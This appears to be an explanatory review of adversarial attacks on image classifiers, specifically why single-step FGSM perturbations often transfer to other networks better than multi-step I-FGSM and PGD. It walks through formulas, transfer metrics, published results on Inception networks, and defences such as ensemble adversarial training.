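# Why single-step adversarial attacks can transfer better than multi-step attacks

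## How single-step and multi-step attacks work, and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The alteration, called a perturbation, is often too faint for a person to notice. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in an image's pixel values and output a probability for each class on a fixed list. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that classifiers mislabel adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation.

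Many adversarial examples transfer, meaning they also fool networks other than the one used to compute them. Researchers first found in 2016 that single-step attacks transferred better than multi-step attacks, even though multi-step attacks fooled the original network far more often.

### The gradient, the surrogate and the target

A classifier's loss function gives a number that is high when the network does badly. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to the true class y of the image x. A probability of 0.9 for the right class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

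The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows how to change an image to raise the loss. It contains one number for each pixel value. The number's sign shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss, and its size shows how fast. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, which has 268,203 numbers for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels. ("Pixel" below means a single value in one channel.) *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why the number of inputs matters. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, then moving every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε.

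To compute the gradient, the attacker needs the network's weights. An attacker who has them is in the white-box setting, but someone attacking a commercial system usually doesn't have them. That attacker can instead query the system many times and work from its answers, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, a network that the attacker has trained or downloaded. The attacker then submits the surrogate's perturbed image to the target model, the network they want to fool. Many papers call the surrogate the source model, and some call the target the victim.

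According to Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient of the target's loss, meaning that it points at least partly uphill on that loss. Attacks transfer because networks that learn the same task tend to learn similar functions, so a direction that is uphill for one is often uphill for another.

### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is the standard single-step attack:

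$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here x is the clean image, y its true class, J the loss, and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, or 0 if the entry is zero. The budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, given below on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary digital images. FGSM computes one gradient, at the clean image, and moves every pixel by the full budget.

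The formula comes from treating the loss as a straight line near x. For a small perturbation δ,

$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, each term of the sum is largest when δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. For logistic regression this is the most damaging perturbation that exists within the budget. For a deep network it is an approximation, and it tends to get worse as ε grows, because the gradient at the far end of a long step may no longer resemble the gradient at the start.

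### Many steps: I-FGSM and PGD

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues proposed this in their paper on the physical world under the name "basic iterative method". It also goes by BIM and by I-FGSM, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists the names as synonyms. Starting from the clean image, x₀ = x, each step is

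$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

The step size α is how far each pixel moves in one step, and t counts the steps. The clipping function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255, moving any pixel outside these limits to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116, while a pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255.

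Papers differ in how they set the step size α. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 when ε = 16. A pixel whose gradient sign never changes then reaches the edge of the budget after 16 steps and stays there. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) set α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so that no pixel can exceed the budget even without clipping. They used ten steps and ε = 16, so α was 1.6. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use the same three values and describe them as common practice in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks.

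A third name, projected gradient descent or PGD, comes from optimisation theory. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM and its relatives as attempts to maximise the loss over a set of allowed perturbations. PGD takes a gradient step and then projects, moving to the nearest point of the allowed set if the step has left it. When the only limit is ε per pixel, projecting amounts to clipping each pixel, so I-FGSM and PGD with sign steps are the same procedure. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) equates the two. In practice, though, PGD often refers to a version with a random starting point inside the budget, as in the training runs of Mądry and colleagues. The first gradient of such a run differs from the one FGSM uses, whereas I-FGSM and FGSM have the same first gradient.

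Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR10, two small image collections. The final losses were very similar, but the end points lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another as measured from the clean image. A network's loss thus seems to have many separate peaks of about the same height within the budget, so a peak's height does little to help an attacker guess which peaks a different network shares.

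### Three pixels

An invented example with three pixels shows how the two attacks part ways. Let the pixels have the values 120, 60 and 200, let a, b and c be the changes that an attacker makes to them, and suppose that the surrogate's loss rises by

20a − 5b + 6c − ac

in some arbitrary unit. The last term ties the first and third pixels together: the more the first brightens, the less the attacker gains from brightening the third. The gradient entries are 20 − c, −5 and 6 − a. At the clean image they are 20, −5 and 6, with signs +, − and +. With ε = 16, FGSM therefore changes the pixels by 16, −16 and 16, giving 136, 44 and 216.

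I-FGSM with four steps of 4 runs as follows.

| Step | Gradient before the step | Total change after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, −5, 6 | 4, −4, 4 |
| 2 | 16, −5, 2 | 8, −8, 8 |
| 3 | 12, −5, −2 | 12, −12, 4 |
| 4 | 16, −5, −6 | 16, −16, 0 |

The third pixel's gradient changes sign halfway, so I-FGSM moves the pixel up for two steps and down for two, returning it to its starting value. This works better on the surrogate, where I-FGSM raises the loss by 400 and FGSM raises it by 240, much less than the 496 predicted by the straight-line approximation. Four more steps of 4 would bring the third pixel down to −16 while clipping kept the other two at the edge of the budget, and the total increase in loss would be 560.

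Suppose a target's loss rises by 20a − 5b + 6c, without the −ac term that links the pixels in the surrogate. Its gradient at the clean image is identical to the surrogate's. On this target FGSM raises the loss by 496, four steps of I-FGSM by 400, and eight steps by 304, the reverse of their order on the surrogate. This reversal depends on the choice of target. If the target had the full −ac term, the order would match the surrogate's, and if it had three-eighths of that term, all three attacks would tie. The example doesn't show how much real networks share, but it shows that either order is possible, depending on whether the target shares the features that the later steps respond to.

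### Targets, norms and size

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong class. It steps down the loss computed for that class, so the plus sign before the step becomes a minus and y becomes the chosen label. Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Several of these are breeds of sled dog, and making a network mistake one breed for another is not much of an achievement, so Kurakin and colleagues often chose the class that the network considered least likely. Making two networks give the same wrong answer is harder than making both of them err, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tests how well the least-likely-class attack transfers,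 but counts any misclassification by the target network as a success.

The budget ε limits the largest change to any pixel, called the L∞ norm of the perturbation. Some attacks instead limit its L2 norm, the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all N pixels change by ε, the L∞ norm is ε and the L2 norm is ε√N. An attack with an L2 budget follows the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length, so it changes some pixels much more than others.

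Attacks with the same L∞ budget can produce perturbations of different L2 lengths. Except where pixel values are clipped at 0 or 255, FGSM changes practically every pixel by the full budget, whereas I-FGSM changes a pixel by less if its gradient changes sign between steps. In the three-pixel example, the FGSM perturbation has an L2 length of 27.7 and the four-step one a length of 22.6. In a comparison at ε = 16, the FGSM perturbation may therefore be longer, and Dong and colleagues suggest that greater length may itself help transfer.

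### Three measures of success

White-box success is the share of adversarial images that fool the surrogate. Papers measure success on the target in two ways, and they use names such as "transfer rate", "fooling rate" and "attack success rate" for both.

The filtered transfer rate is calculated only over the adversarial images that fooled the surrogate, and is the share of those that also fool the target. It fits the attacker that Kurakin and colleagues describe, who tests each image on the surrogate and discards the failures before sending anything. It also matches the definition of transfer in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which starts from an example that already fools the first model. The unfiltered target error is the share of all adversarial images that the target misclassifies, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. It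 fits an attacker who sends every image, and Wang and colleagues use it in their benchmark.

The two can disagree about which attack is better. Suppose that an attacker runs both attacks on the same 100 images, all of which both networks classify correctly beforehand, with these invented results:

| | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the surrogate | 60 | 100 |
| Images that fool both networks | 33 | 40 |
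| Images that fool only the target | 3 | 0 |
| White-box success | 60% | 100% |
| Filtered transfer rate | 55% | 40% |
| Unfiltered target error | 36% | 40% |

FGSM leads I-FGSM by 15 points on the filtered measure but trails by 4 on the unfiltered one. Part of its lead comes from the filter, because the 60 images on which FGSM fools the surrogate are probably the easier ones, while I-FGSM's filtered rate covers all 100. If 34 of I-FGSM's 40 successes on the target were among those same 60 images, its rate on them would be 57%, slightly above FGSM's. A high filtered rate for an attack with low white-box success is therefore weak evidence that its perturbations transfer better. When white-box success is 100%, the two measures are equal.

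Measured transfer also depends on which clean images are used. The unfiltered test in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* used randomly sampled images, and its standard Inception v3 network, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled only about 78% of them correctly before any attack, so roughly 22% would count as errors even without one. Dong and colleagues avoided this by keeping only images that every network in the test classified correctly. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) requires only the target to classify the clean image correctly. *TREND* (2020) adds that raw counts of transferred images depend on the clean accuracy of both networks, since a more accurate network starts with more correct answers that an attack can change. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), even when all the clean images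 are classified correctly, the common protocol of untargeted attacks at ε = 16 can overstate transfer because it permits a large distortion and accepts any wrong label.

### The puzzle

An attack that is better at raising the surrogate's loss is often worse against a similar network. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with the widely used network ResNet-50 as surrogate, single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and ten-step I-FGSM on 99.6%. Against VGG-16, an older network with a different design, the figures were 54.6% for FGSM and 36.5% for I-FGSM. These are unfiltered errors, so filtering cannot have produced the reversal. FGSM also did better against all eleven other targets, five of which had defences against adversarial examples, although its lead on two of the defended ones was under one percentage point.

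## 2014 to 2017: the first measurements and the overfitting conjecture

### Near-linear networks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014 while trying to explain why adversarial examples exist, before anyone had compared its transfer with that of I-FGSM. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Earlier researchers had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity, which might leave small pockets of wrong answers among the right ones. Engineers deliberately build networks from near-linear parts because these are easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes all others on unchanged.

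If the loss is nearly a straight line from the clean image to the edge of the budget, the attacker needs only one gradient. FGSM worked well on the small networks of the time. With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, it caused a maxout network, whose units are also made of straight-line pieces, to misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A classifier with no hidden layers had an error rate of 99.9%.

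Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction for one image and plotted the network's score for each class. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the network misclassified the image over wide, continuous ranges of ε. This suggests that a perturbation's direction matters more than its exact end point, and that a second network with a roughly similar gradient will probably also fail somewhere along the same line.

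Goodfellow and colleagues also wanted to explain why different networks often give an adversarial image the same wrong label. They hypothesized that the networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. To test this, they computed adversarial images on a maxout network and showed them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the radial basis function network and the maxout network both erred, they did so 54.3% of the time. Each MNIST image has nine possible wrong classes, so guessing evenly among them would give about 11% agreement. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer but not all of it.

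Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation fits larger networks less well. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) computed the gradients of five ImageNet networks and found them almost orthogonal to one another, which they took as evidence against the explanation. This finding may not rule it out, because the explanation requires only a positive dot product and a large enough perturbation budget. In an image with 150,528 pixel values, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.003, so a cosine near zero can still be well above chance.

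Another objection to the linear explanation comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of its input space, and a strict reading of the linear explanation implies that a clean image and its FGSM version lie in the same region. In the 2019 measurements, they lay in different regions, and the network was more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This rules out the strict reading but not a looser one, because a function with many slight bends can still be nearly linear.

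If the loss were exactly linear over the whole budget, the gradient would have the same signs at every step, and I-FGSM would finish at the same image that FGSM reaches in one step. Any difference in transfer must therefore come from places where the loss is nonlinear. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured the departure from linearity on a standard Inception v3 network. The perturbations from a single-step and a multi-step attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.13, equivalent to an angle of about 83 degrees, and the single-step attack reached only about 19% of the multi-step attack's loss. So the two attacks produce very different perturbations on ImageNet, and the linear explanation does not determine which should transfer better.

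### Adversarial images on paper

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* gave the first sign that extra steps produce more fragile perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone, cropped the photographs and fed them back to the Inception v3 network on which they had computed the attacks. They held the phone by hand and didn't carefully control the lighting or angle, so that small variations could spoil a perturbation that depended on exact pixel values. The experiment therefore tested whether perturbations survived changes to the image, rather than whether they transferred to another network.

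"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" printed and photographed adversarial images and reported a destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that failed in the photograph. An attack counted as successful if the network classified the clean image correctly and the adversarial image incorrectly. With 102 randomly chosen images per attack and ε = 16, the rate was 12.5% for FGSM, 40.4% for I-FGSM, and 72.2% for the iterative attack that aims at the least likely class.

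Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the test on images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence before printing. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for FGSM, as one would expect, but rose to 60.0% for I-FGSM and 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. They suggested that multi-step attacks reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", meaning changes to many pixels that work only in exact combination, and that printing and photographing break the combination.

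Their figures for all photographs, including those where the attack had failed beforehand, are less consistent. At ε = 16 the network misclassified 64% of the FGSM photographs and 51% of the I-FGSM ones. At ε = 8 the rates were 51% and 49%. At ε = 4 the rate was higher for I-FGSM, at 52% against 47%, although in that batch the network also did worse on the clean photographs. With about 100 images in each group, differences of this size could be due to chance. The evidence for fragility therefore rests mostly on the destruction rates, which are filtered and so have the same weakness as filtered transfer rates.

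A cleaner test used the same 1,000 images at ε = 16 and replaced the printer with artificial changes. Altering the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM images. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the multi-step attacks, while FGSM images were the most robust overall. Blur and compression remove fine detail that changes in brightness and contrast mostly preserve, so the results fit the idea that I-FGSM's extra success on its own network depends on fine detail. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) later used the same measure, the destruction rate, to show that attacks designed to withstand random noise also withstand other changes to the image.

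None of this involved a second network. But if a slight blur stops a perturbation from fooling the network it was computed on, the perturbation seems unlikely to fool a different one.

### Four Inception networks

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between networks in their other 2016 paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained four ImageNet classifiers from scratch, all of them Inception models, so the result concerns transfer between similar networks. Networks A and B were both Inception v3 and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Network C was an Inception v3 that used exponential linear units (ELUs), which curve smoothly for negative inputs where a ReLU is flat. Network D was an Inception v4.

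Each of the four networks served as the surrogate for attacks on the other three, which makes 12 surrogate-target pairs. For every surrogate and attack, Kurakin and colleagues computed adversarial images from 1,000 randomly sampled test images at ε = 16. I-FGSM took 20 steps of size 1. The figures below are top-1 error rates, the percentage of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is not the true class.

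| Surrogate → target | FGSM, filtered | I-FGSM, filtered | FGSM, unfiltered | I-FGSM, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 56 | 46 | 52 | 51 |
| A → C | 58 | 45 | 53 | 50 |
| A → D | 47 | 33 | 45 | 42 |
| B → A | 58 | 41 | 52 | 50 |
| B → C | 59 | 40 | 54 | 51 |
| B → D | 51 | 30 | 48 | 43 |
| C → A | 56 | 44 | 53 | 47 |
| C → B | 58 | 44 | 55 | 46 |
| C → D | 52 | 32 | 50 | 40 |
| D → A | 50 | 35 | 47 | 43 |
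| D → B | 54 | 39 | 51 | 46 |
| D → C | 52 | 37 | 49 | 45 |
| Average | 54.3 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 46.2 |

FGSM transfers better in every row on both measures, but its lead averages 15 points on the filtered measure and fewer than 5 on the unfiltered one. Kurakin and colleagues put the filtered figures in the body of the paper and the unfiltered ones in an appendix, where they wrote that both show the same behaviour. The order is the same, but the effect looks much larger to someone who reads only the main table.

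### What the filter adds

Filtering compares the two attacks on different sets of images. The surrogates misclassified about 66% of FGSM images and 76% of I-FGSM images on average, but both figures include images that the networks get wrong without any attack, about 22% for a standard Inception v3. The filter removes those images. Assuming they would stay misclassified after the attack, this leaves about 440 of 1,000 images for FGSM and 540 for I-FGSM. About 240 of the FGSM images (54%) and 210 of the I-FGSM images (39%) then transfer, so an attacker who starts with the same 1,000 photographs and filters gets only slightly more working images from FGSM. FGSM's 15-point lead in transfer rate matters to an attacker who pays for each image submitted or risks detection with each one.

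Clean errors raise both attacks' figures in the unfiltered comparison by a similar amount, which makes the attacks look more alike than they are. If 22 of the 51 points and 22 of the 46 would have been errors anyway, FGSM added about 29 points of error and I-FGSM about 24. A rate near 50% on 1,000 images also has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the one-point lead from A to B is too small to be meaningful by itself. FGSM's lead in all 12 comparisons is some evidence of a real difference, though the comparisons aren't independent, since each surrogate supplied the images for three targets. The ELU network contributed the largest leads, which averaged 8 points, compared with 3 for the rest.

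Top-5 error gives stronger support. It counts an answer as wrong only when the true class is missing from the network's five highest-ranked classes, so the perturbation has to lower the true class's rank further to cause an error.

| Average, % | FGSM | I-FGSM | Iterative least-likely-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's error, top-1 | 65.8 | 76.0 | 99.5 |
| Filtered transfer rate, top-1 | 54.3 | 38.8 | 11.9 |
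| Unfiltered target error, top-1 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 30.8 |
| Surrogate's error, top-5 | 46.8 | 74.0 | 95.8 |
| Filtered transfer rate, top-5 | 43.8 | 14.3 | 5.8 |
| Unfiltered target error, top-5 | 25.9 | 16.6 | 11.3 |

Clean top-5 error was only about 6%. Without filtering, FGSM therefore added about 20 points of top-5 error on the targets and I-FGSM added about 11, even though I-FGSM caused far more top-5 errors on the surrogate. Because these figures involve no filtering, the choice of filter cannot explain the reversal. The single-step advantage in these networks was real, but it was small by one common measure and large by another.

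The I-FGSM in this test was also oddly weak. After 20 steps with full access to the surrogate's weights, it still failed to fool the surrogate on about a quarter of the images, whereas the ten-step version in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues fooled its surrogate almost every time. Whatever weakened the attack on the surrogate may also have made it less effective on the targets.

Across the three attacks, the more reliably an attack fooled its surrogate, the less it transferred, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the two might be inversely related in general. The most striking example is the least-likely-class attack, which had over 99% success on the surrogate but a filtered transfer rate of 12%. However, this attack also aims at one particular wrong class, even though any mistake by the target counts as a success, so its poor transfer may come from that goal, the number of steps,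 or both.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the single-step version of the least-likely-class attack, so the effect of taking more steps can be roughly separated from the effect of changing the goal. The attack caused an average unfiltered error of about 42% when transferred in both directions between standard Inception v3 and v4 networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports results that average 48% for FGSM, 44% for I-FGSM and 29% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. Going from one step to 20 lowered the error by about 4 points for the untargeted attacks and about 12 for the least-likely-class attacks. Changing the goal lowered it by about 6 points even with a single step. These differences are only approximate because the two papers used separately trained networks and different images, but they suggest that repetition alone reduces the transfer of an ordinary untargeted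 attack less than the third column of the table implies.

Transfer also depended on the perturbation budget, ε. Between the two ordinary Inception v3 networks, raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the surrogate by less than 1%, but increased the number that fooled both networks by more than 20%. At these budgets, a larger perturbation mainly improves transfer, because the attack has little left to gain on the surrogate.

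### The overfitting conjecture

Kurakin and colleagues gave a possible reason in a single sentence: "iterative methods tend to overfit to specific network parameters". In the same passage they wrote that they "haven't studied this phenomenon further". Later papers have repeated the idea so often that readers can easily forget how tentative it was.

The term "overfitting" comes from training, where a model overfits if it learns quirks of its training images and then does worse on new ones. An attack adjusts pixels instead of weights and fits them to the surrogate instead of to training data. Early steps might exploit features of the loss that many networks share, while later steps might exploit features that only the surrogate has, such as the −ac term in the three-pixel example.

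If the overfitting conjecture is right, the loss on the target should rise at first and then level off or fall as the attack continues, while the loss on the surrogate keeps rising. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps from ε by a fixed formula and reported results only after the last step, so their results can't show whether this happens. They also kept the step size at 1, and later work found that the step size matters.

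The same year, Liu and colleagues published a picture showing what overfitting to a surrogate might look like. For one photograph of an anemone fish, they plotted how five networks classified points on a plane through image space, spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The boundaries of the regions they classified correctly lined up closely, but only VGG-16 had a small hole of misclassified points inside its boundary. An attack that settles in such a hole fools only VGG-16, whereas a long move along the gradient crosses the boundary that all five share. The picture covers only one image and one plane.

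The same paper also contains evidence that points the other way, from a comparison in which iterating barely reduced transfer. Liu and colleagues compared a single-step attack, which followed the gradient itself and not its sign, with 100 iterations of Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm. They adjusted both attacks so that the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 23, and used 100 images that all five networks classified correctly when clean. Averaged over the 20 pairs of different networks, the targets misclassified 82% of the single-step images and 80% of the optimised ones. Nearly all of that gap came from a single surrogate, GoogLeNet. With the other four surrogates, both attacks averaged about 83%.

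Liu and colleagues matched the length of the perturbations, which the Inception experiments did not do. Under a shared L∞ budget, FGSM's perturbations are usually longer, which may account for some of its lead. Length certainly matters when perturbations are very short. When Liu and colleagues let the optimiser stop at a root-mean-square change between 1.2 and 1.6, its images always fooled the surrogate, but the other networks still classified between 84% and 100% of them correctly.

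This doesn't refute the conjecture, because Liu and colleagues allowed much larger distortions than ε = 16 permits, tested only 100 images and used a different optimiser. Two attacks also have less room to differ at an error rate of 80%. But by the end of 2016, an explanation other than overfitting could account for at least part of the same numbers.

### Defences that counted on poor transfer

The finding mattered immediately for defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* measured transfer as a side question and was mainly about adversarial training, in which engineers mix adversarial images into the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Generating each image in 20 steps would have required a great deal of computation on ImageNet, and Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit when they tried iterative attacks in training. They instead generated the images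 by applying the single-step least-likely-class attack to the network as it trained.

The defence appeared very effective against single-step attacks. At ε = 16, it raised the network's accuracy on single-step adversarial images from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to its 77.6% accuracy on clean images. But it gave no useful protection against multi-step attacks. Accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network, and accuracy under I-FGSM was slightly lower than without the defence. Because multi-step attacks transferred poorly, Kurakin and colleagues argued that their network still had indirect protection against them when the attacker had no access to it.

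When Kurakin and colleagues trained the network on FGSM images computed with the true label, its accuracy rose to 87.0% on such images, compared with 76.6% on clean ones, even though an attack should not make an image easier to classify. They called this label leaking, because a single step changes images so regularly that the network can learn to read the true label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

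Tramèr and colleagues showed that the apparent robustness was misleading even against single-step attacks. Training a network on its own single-step adversarial images rewards a low loss on whatever images the attack produces, and the network can achieve this in two ways. It can become robust, so that no image within the perturbation budget has a high loss. Or its loss surface can become sharply curved around the training images, so that the gradient at the clean image points toward a harmless perturbation. In the second case, called gradient masking, harmful perturbations still exist, but an attacker who follows the gradient misses them.

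They examined the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the earlier paper and found signs of the second outcome. A single step reached 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach, down from about 19% in the standard network. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations dropped from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the standard network, so the loss surface around the images was steep but misleading.

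If the attacker's own gradient is the problem, a gradient from another network should work better, and it did. The table gives top-1 error rates in percent at ε = 16, measured on 10,000 images per attack. Inception ResNet v2 is a related Google network that Tramèr and colleagues trained the same way.

| Target network | Clean images | Single step, own gradient | Single step, transferred from Inception v4 | Random start, own gradient |
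|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 | 80.0 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 64.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 56.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 |

A single-step white-box attack is stronger than a transferred attack against the standard networks, as expected, but weaker against the adversarially trained ones. Goodfellow and colleagues had recorded a smaller effect of this kind in 2014, when an adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM images computed on it and 19.6% of those computed on an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues also found that images computed on the adversarially trained networks were weaker against ordinary targets, which made these networks poor surrogates.

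The last column shows their remedy for an attacker with white-box access. It takes a small random step of size α to get away from the bent region, and only then computes a gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y))$$

Here z is random noise with a separate value for each pixel. The figures in the table come from the least-likely-class version with α = ε/2, so each pixel moves by 8 at random and then by 8 according to the gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that followed the gradient in both steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient.

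The random start also bears on the overfitting conjecture. Adding it made the attack fool every network more often in the white-box setting but transfer less well. For example, it lowered the error rate from 39.2% to 37.2% for transfer from standard Inception v3 to v4, and from 35.6% to 30.7% for transfer from standard v3 to its adversarially trained counterpart. FGSM and I-FGSM show the same trade-off, but this attack computes only one gradient, so a long run of steps cannot be the cause here.

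Another possible reason is that the random move makes the perturbation shorter and less guided by the gradient, which would be expected to reduce transfer whether or not the perturbation had overfitted anything. At each pixel, the random move and the gradient move either agree, for a total change of 16, or cancel to zero. If the random signs are independent of the gradient's, about half the pixels end up unchanged. The perturbation then has about 71% of the L2 length of an ordinary single step, and only half of its budget goes to following a gradient.

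### Training on other networks' attacks

In ordinary adversarial training, the network being trained also generates the attacks, so it can lower its loss by generating weak ones. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this problem with ensemble adversarial training. The adversarial examples in each training batch come either from the network being trained or from one of several pretrained networks that stay fixed. Training does not change the fixed networks' gradients, so the network being trained can lower its loss on their perturbations only by learning to classify the images correctly.

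To test the trained networks, they used adversarial examples made on three networks not used in the training, and on those three combined, with five attacks that included FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD. They reported the worst error rate over all 20 combinations of source and attack. For Inception v3 it was 51.2% without a defence, 40.8% with ordinary adversarial training and 33.4% with the better of two ensemble-trained versions. For Inception ResNet v2 the figures were 44.4%, 34.5% and 27.0%. The 27.0% was only about 7 points above that network's error on clean images.

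Ensemble training sacrificed some white-box robustness. The Inception v3 version with the 33.4% worst case misclassified 43.3% of single-step images computed on its own gradient, compared with 26.6% after ordinary adversarial training, and it was no safer against white-box multi-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues accepted this trade-off because they were defending against attackers who rely on transfer. They reported that FGSM attacks transferred better in their tests than iterative attacks or those with a random start. This confirmed the single-step advantage on defended targets and with surrogates from outside the Inception family, including two ResNets. It also meant that the defence had been shown to work mainly against single-step attacks.

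Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 finished first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences at NIPS, a machine learning conference. It correctly classified 95.3% of the competitors' adversarial images, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. After they released the network, most of the final defence entries built on it. It also became a standard target for new transfer attacks, and those that succeeded against it used many steps and added momentum or random changes to the input.

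## 2017 and 2018: momentum and random input changes overturn the single-step lead

### Two opposite failures

In 2017, Dong and colleagues took up the overfitting conjecture and argued that FGSM and I-FGSM both transfer badly, for opposite reasons. FGSM underfits the surrogate because its linear approximation of the loss is poor at ε = 16, and it often fails to fool even that network. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient at every step, but it overfits the surrogate because it follows that gradient greedily and tends to end at a poor local maximum. No small move from there raises the surrogate's loss, but other networks may still classify the image correctly.

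On this account, FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM only because underfitting reduces transfer less than overfitting does. A multi-step attack that avoids the poor maxima should transfer better than either. If the earlier suggestion that white-box success and transfer might be inversely related held in general, such an attack would be impossible.

### Training a perturbation

Dong and colleagues compared computing an adversarial example to training a network. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) matches the parts of one process to the parts of the other. The last row of the table below follows from the other rows, since an attack on a single surrogate uses all of its "training data" at every step.

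| Training a network | Computing an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Pixel values |
| Training data | Surrogate models |
| Test data | Target models |
| One pass through the training data (an epoch) | One step |

If the comparison with overfitting holds, its usual remedies should have counterparts in adversarial attacks. Engineers help a network do well on new data by training it on more examples, using a better optimisation algorithm, or altering the examples at random. Similarly, an attacker can use several surrogates, change how the attack combines its gradients, or alter the image at random before computing each gradient. By 2018 researchers had tried all three methods on ImageNet, and each improved the transfer of multi-step attacks.

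Yao, Zhang and colleagues formalised the analogy in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024). They treat each trained network as a random draw from a distribution of networks. The ideal perturbation maximises the expected loss over that distribution, while a real attack maximises the average loss over N surrogates. They define "transferability error" as the expected loss of the ideal perturbation minus the expected loss of the perturbation the attacker found. They prove that this error is at most twice the largest gap, over all inputs, between the expected loss and the surrogates' average loss.

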